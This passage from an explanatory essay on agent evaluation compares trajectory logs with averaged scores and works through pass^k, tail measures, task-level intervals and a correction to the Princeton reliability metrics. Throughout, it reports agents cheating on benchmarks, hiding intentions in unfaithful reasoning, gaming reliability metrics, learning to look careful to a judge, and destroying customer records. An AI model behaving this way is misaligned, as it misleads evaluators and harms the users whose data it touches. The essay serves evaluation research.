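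In the τ-bench study, the GPT-5 judge marked 35 tasks as faulty, but the researchers agreed on only 23. The Sonnet 4.5 judge marked 33, and the researchers agreed on 24. Dropping every task that either judge flagged would have removed many sound ones.

Human readers disagree too. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' team independently judged whether 39 passing trajectories were legitimate passes. They agreed on 34, but because most passes fell into the same category, agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.25). The same researcher was harsher in all five disagreements, which suggests that the two applied different standards rather than misread the logs.

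Long logs make cheating harder to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 trajectories in which research agents cheated. In most of them, the researchers had inserted the cheating. In the median trajectory, 0.6 percent of the commands were part of the cheating, so at that rate a judge reading 1,000 commands would have to find about six.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to rates. For example, Kapoor and colleagues had human reviewers check samples of the runs that Docent flagged, and the reviewers confirmed 87 to 100 percent of them. They did not check for cases that Docent missed, so the true number of broken instructions could be considerably higher than reported.

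This objection is much weaker against individual findings. A judge that flags a wrong payment can point to the step where it happened, and a person can then check whether the judge is right. A score of zero alone gives them nothing to check. The faults in the 25 τ-bench tasks can be checked in the same way, because anyone can compare the answer keys with the policy.

Reading transcripts costs money that evaluators could spend on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues expect reading to be the better use of it, because the judge reads a transcript only a few times, while the agent's model rereads its history at every step. Caching reduces this advantage. The invented 30-step episode from the discussion of token prices cost $0.44 to run. Reading its 60,000-token log once at the full price of $3 per million tokens would cost $0.18, so three readings would cost more than another run. More runs would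 reduce the uncertainty about the success rate, but they wouldn't reveal a wrong answer key.

### What a full trajectory leaves out

A trajectory can omit changes that the agent never observed, such as the duplicate payments in UndoBench. It can also omit how other software reacts to the agent's actions. Suppose the company's software automatically emails customers that their accounts are closed when their records are deleted. 14 people could receive that email without any sign of it in the trajectory, because the database agent didn't send it.

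An agent's own tests are weak evidence of success. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave coding agents a series of related features to build and graded the results with hidden tests. The average pass rate on the hidden tests was 52.9 percent when the agent's last test of its own work had passed, and 47.9 percent when it had failed. A judge that treated "all tests passed" in a log as proof of success would often be wrong.

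The log may not show whether cheating worked either. *BenchShield* (2026) found cheating in 314 of 456 trajectories, but the ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score. Finding out requires extra logging inside the grading software.

Two trajectories with the same model name may come from different models, and the log would not show the difference. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day the new version came out. Another service could send successive requests to differently compressed copies of a model.

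An agent's reasons for acting are the hardest thing to recover from a trajectory. Many companies that sell access to models provide only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none. Luo and colleagues count a pass as cheating only if the act is deceptive in itself or there is evidence that the agent knowingly chose the shortcut. Without the reasoning, some deliberate cheating will look like an honest mistake to a judge. Cao and colleagues note that their checks can't detect an agent that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning.

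Where the log does include reasoning, that reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what led to the action. The model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its answers, and can leave out a consideration that influenced it or give a justification that played no part. If the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, that is a good reason to look closely at the run, but an agent may have such a plan without mentioning it. The reasoning therefore counts as a claim by the agent, like its other claims in the log.

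## Should trajectory data replace averaged scores?

Researchers hold three broad positions on what an evaluation should report.

One view is that the trajectories are the main result. Kirgis and colleagues come close to this view. They want developers to release logs by default with every new model, benchmark and large leaderboard, restricting access where necessary. The best argument for treating trajectories as the main result is that readers can calculate the average from them but can't reconstruct them from the average. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, call mean task success "the least informative form" of evidence. They want benchmarks to report trajectories, severity and the worst outcomes instead of means.

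The second position is to keep the average and add to it. In *New Paper*, an article introducing the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call for "reporting reliability profiles alongside accuracy, not instead of it". A few more columns would show much of what an average misses, and readers could still compare agents in one table.

The third position is that one score is enough. Kirgis and colleagues describe a version of it, "a win is a win", and argue against it. The strongest argument for it is that a company has to pick one agent, so someone will have to combine the evidence anyway. If deleting a customer's record matters, the grader should fail any episode in which it happens, and the average will then reflect it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict future behaviour, and that a success may depend on a shortcut that won't work elsewhere.

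### The case for averages

An average score lets a reader compare two agents without reading their trajectories. The comparison works only if both agents had the same tasks, budget and grader, and Pan and colleagues note that rankings change with the choice of tasks, the running time and the judge. Differences in these conditions would also make two sets of trajectories hard to compare.

Averages also make good use of limited data. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the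 first 93 tokens were identical, but one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

With typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, assuming a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing rates of rare events takes far more data. Under the same assumptions, distinguishing a completion rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent takes about 380 independent episodes per agent, while distinguishing a violation rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent takes about 2,300.

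A third advantage of an average is that it includes every episode, so nobody can choose which ones count. Someone with 60,000 trajectories can find an example of almost anything. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, printed real examples of costly airline mistakes but did not report how often such mistakes occurred.

Finally, averages are cheap. The harness has already graded each episode, so calculating the mean costs nothing more.

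### What it costs to release trajectories

Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object to releasing logs because of contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They propose anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

Contamination is the hardest of these problems for a public benchmark. A successful trajectory is a worked solution. If it ends up in a model's training data, or an agent finds it online, later scores will rise without any gain in ability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by releasing a task's trajectories only after they retire the task, but by then the models that produced them may be out of date.

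Privacy matters most for logs from real use. Deleting every customer's name could make it impossible to tell whether the agent opened the wrong customer's record. Replacing each name with a fixed label, such as "customer 12", would preserve that evidence, though other details in the log might still identify the person.

Storage is a much smaller problem. The 60,000 trajectories from Bjarnason and colleagues contain 25.6 billion tokens, an average of about 430,000 each. At roughly four bytes per token, the full set takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Having a model read them all once at $3 per million tokens would cost about $77,000.

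An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by publishing the per-episode records and restricting access to the trajectories. A record of how the episode ended, which constraints the agent broke, how many steps it took and what it cost doesn't reveal the solution and need not identify anyone. Readers could then calculate their own summaries, and auditors could check the records against the full trajectories.

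### Repeated success: pass^k

An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task has the same average score as one that always solves the same 90 percent of tasks. But pass^8, the probability of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, is 0.9^8 = 0.43 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The first agent is better for a user who can retry, because it will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts at any task.

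Evaluators estimate these probabilities from n runs of each task. If c of the runs succeed, then for that task

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

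The evaluator calculates either measure for each task and then averages over the tasks. The table shows two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The last column shows what pass^5 would be if an agent's chance of success were the same on every task.

| Agent | pass@5 | Average | pass^5 | pass^5 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
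| Devstral-2 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents were much more consistent than they would have been if every task were equally hard for them. But less than half of DeepSWE-preview's average score came from tasks it could be expected to solve five times in a row.

Other benchmarks show similar gaps. τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. At the time, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of attempts at its retail tasks but had a pass^8 of 25 percent, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). On the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

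Estimates from few runs can be very rough when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20 percent, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, the true probability is 0.8^8, or 17 percent. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a similar warning about pass@k and proposes a Bayesian method that also estimates the uncertainty.

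The choice of measure should depend on how people will use the agent. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, runs each task five times and reports the average with a 95 percent interval, along with pass^5. It leaves out pass@k because its intended users don't want to keep retrying. With five runs per task, an evaluator could publish how many tasks had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes. Readers with different needs could then calculate the average, pass@k or pass^k for any k up to 5.

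### Tail measures and hard limits

A mean loss can also be the same for very different agents. A tail measure summarises only the worst episodes. The most common one is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)].

Here Z is the value of an outcome, and VaR_α(Z) is the cut-off for the worst fraction α of outcomes. For losses, this means averaging the largest ones. The table shows three agents whose losses over 100 episodes have the same mean.

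| Losses in 100 episodes | Mean | Mean of worst 5% | Mean of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in one episode | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 in each of five episodes | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The worst-5-percent mean separates the first agent from the other two, but is the same for those two. When no more than 5 percent of episodes have a loss, the worst 5 percent include all of them, so the tail mean is the overall mean divided by 0.05. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that, for returns, CVaR moves exactly with the mean if imperfect runs are rarer than the chosen fraction. An evaluator should therefore report the tail mean at more than one cut-off, or report the largest loss as well.

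Tail measures are also hard to estimate, because they depend on few episodes. If an agent has a 1 percent chance per episode of losing 100, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 episodes without a loss, and both tail means would then be zero.

The simplest alternative is a hard limit, like the ceiling on irreversible loss. A company could reject any agent that sends customer data to outsiders too often, then choose among the rest by completion rate. An agent that leaks nothing in testing may still leak too often in use, so the limit should apply to the upper confidence bound on its leak rate.

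### Intervals that respect repeated runs

Running the same task many times says little about how the agent would do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to account for this. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average is

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / N) / M.

The variance between tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. The variance within tasks comes from random differences between runs of the same task. Adding runs reduces only the second, while adding tasks reduces both.

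In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48 percent of the 400 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95 percent interval of about 43 to 53 percent. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which gives an interval of 34 to 63 percent.

An evaluator can get a more precise average from the same number of episodes by using more tasks. The table applies the formula to that example, in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

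| Tasks | Runs of each | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

With one run of each task, the evaluator can't measure consistency. Running each of 80 tasks five times would be a reasonable compromise if consistency and task coverage both matter.

The interval also depends on whether the result is meant to apply to new tasks. If the evaluator only wants to know how the agent does on those 20 tasks, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and the standard error falls to 2.0 points. A published interval should therefore state whether it covers new tasks or only new runs of the same tasks.

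Comparisons between two agents are more precise when both attempt the same tasks, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 banking support tasks before and after further training. Its average score rose from 47.9 to 62.4 percent. They report a standard error of 1.2 points for this gain, but combining the standard errors of the two averages as if the tasks had been different would give about 4.5.

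The average still left out a lot. The observed success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on seven, although some of these changes were probably due to chance. Training made almost no difference to pass@20 across all five business areas. This suggests that the model got better at repeating solutions it could already find but learned to solve few new tasks.

### How the Princeton study combines its metrics

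Rabanser and colleagues reduce their metrics to an overall reliability score in two stages:

Consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource consistency) / 3

Robustness = (fault + environment + prompt robustness) / 3

Predictability = 1 − Brier score

Reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3.

Trajectory consistency is itself the average of two metrics, one for whether the agent takes the same types of action in each run and one for whether it takes them in the same order.

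Weighting the components equally at each stage gives them unequal weights in the total score. Predictability, which depends on the agent's stated confidence, makes up a third of the total, while outcome consistency makes up a ninth. A review on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, objects that the right weights depend on the use, so a bank might care most about violations and a researcher about something else. It also warns that the score may count the same property twice if the metrics are correlated.

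The weights affect the ranking on Princeton University's tracker. The leading agent scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, and the runner-up scores 0.84, 0.80 and 0.95. The runner-up is ahead on consistency and robustness, so it would rank first if the score left out predictability.

The tracker's figures support the decision to keep safety out of the total and treat it as a hard constraint. If safety counted as a fourth, equally weighted part, every agent's overall score would rise, even that of the least safe agent, which broke a constraint in about a third of its tasks. That agent's safety score of 0.77 is still higher than its reliability score of 0.69.

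### Did reliability improve less than accuracy?

The study's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved somewhat on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but reliability has less room to improve because even its lowest score is fairly high. The best accuracy covers 76 percent of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one, and the best reliability covers 58 percent. Accuracy is still ahead on this measure, but by much less than in the raw ranges.

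Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why their view could be wrong:

- The choice of metrics is partly subjective. They settled the list before running the experiments, so that the results couldn't influence it.
- Reliability may stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They think this would take 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for autonomous work where mistakes are costly.
- Progress may be slow only by comparison. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99.

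The reliability score can't replace accuracy, because an agent can be reliably bad. On the tracker, an agent with 27.6 percent accuracy ranks above one with 52.8 percent. An agent could get a perfect reliability score by always solving the same one task in 100, in the same way and at the same cost, and correctly predicting that it would fail the others.

### The error in the consistency formula

In the study's first version, the outcome consistency score did not fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as intended. If p is the share of successful runs, the formula was

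consistency = 1 − (sample variance) / (p × (1 − p)),

with negative results set to 0. Suppose four of five runs succeed. The sample variance divides by four instead of five, which gives 0.20, while p × (1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The result is 1 − 0.20 / 0.16 = −0.25, which became 0. The same happened to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored no better than one that succeeded in three.

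Four readers independently reported the mistake. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives 0.36 for four successes in five.

Replacing the sample variance, which Princeton gives as the cause of the problem, would not have fixed the formula on its own. The observed variance of a set of successes and failures is always p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, so dividing it by p × (1 − p) gives 1 and the score is still 0. The correction works because it also changes the divisor to 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

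This change makes the consistency score rise with accuracy once an agent succeeds more than half the time, although the original denominator was meant to separate the two. If an agent improves from 80 to 90 percent on every task, its corrected consistency score should rise from about 0.36 to 0.64, apart from a small upward bias when there are few runs. The predictability score can also rise with accuracy. An agent that reports its overall success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if that rate is 50 percent and 0.84 if it is 80 percent. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore come from the gain in accuracy.

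An evaluator who had kept the number of successes per task could correct the old scores in minutes, but the scores alone would not be enough, because a task scored 0 might have had one to four successes.

### How more metrics can mislead

Reporting many metrics makes it easier to find one that makes an agent look good. If an evaluator compares two equally good agents on 12 independent metrics, using the usual 5 percent significance threshold for each, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one metric will show a significant difference. A developer could then publish that metric and leave out the other 11. Fixing the list of metrics in advance, as the Princeton team did, helps only if the evaluator also publishes every result.

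Developers can also train agents to do well on a metric without making them more useful, and some of the metrics in this field are easy to satisfy:

- An agent with an 80 percent chance on a task has an outcome consistency of about 0.36. It could raise this to 1 by always giving up.
- An agent could improve its resource consistency by using up its whole budget every time.
- An agent could avoid irreversible actions by asking for approval at every step, which would shift the work to the people supervising it.

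Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores could create a false sense of security and help justify releasing an agent too early.

Agents can game completion rates too, as those that passed coding tasks by finding the reference solutions did. Reporting opposing metrics together makes these tricks easier to notice. For example, an agent that gives up on every task is more consistent but completes none of them. Publishing trajectories also helps, but if developers train agents to satisfy the judge that reads the trajectories, the agents may learn to look careful without being careful. Evaluators should therefore keep some checks private.

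### Which decisions need a single number?

Ranking agents requires a single scale, and so does most reinforcement learning, because the program has to determine which of two runs was better. But that scale doesn't have to be the completion rate or the same for everyone.

Agents A and B from the first example each completed 8 of 10 database tasks. A stopped safely twice, while B destroyed customer records in one episode and ran out of budget in another. Suppose a completed task is worth $20 to a company and each safe stop costs $5 of an employee's time. Ignoring running costs and B's forbidden reads, A is worth (8 × $20 − 2 × $5) / 10 = $15 per episode. If the lost records cost the company $1,000, B is worth (8 × $20 − $1,000) / 10 = −$84 per episode. B would be the better choice only if losing the records cost less than $10.

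A benchmark's designers can't know this cost for every company, but they can publish the per-episode records and let each company apply its own values. They can also keep a headline average for quick comparison if they report it with an interval and the number of serious violations.

A yes-or-no decision about releasing an agent can depend on several thresholds at once. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandbox into real use, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft. The thresholds should depend on whether a person checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews each suggestion. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that changes a customer database without supervision.

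Developers don't need a single summary number to find out why an agent failed. To prevent another deletion, for example, they need to see the steps that led to the last one, which an average over a million episodes doesn't show.
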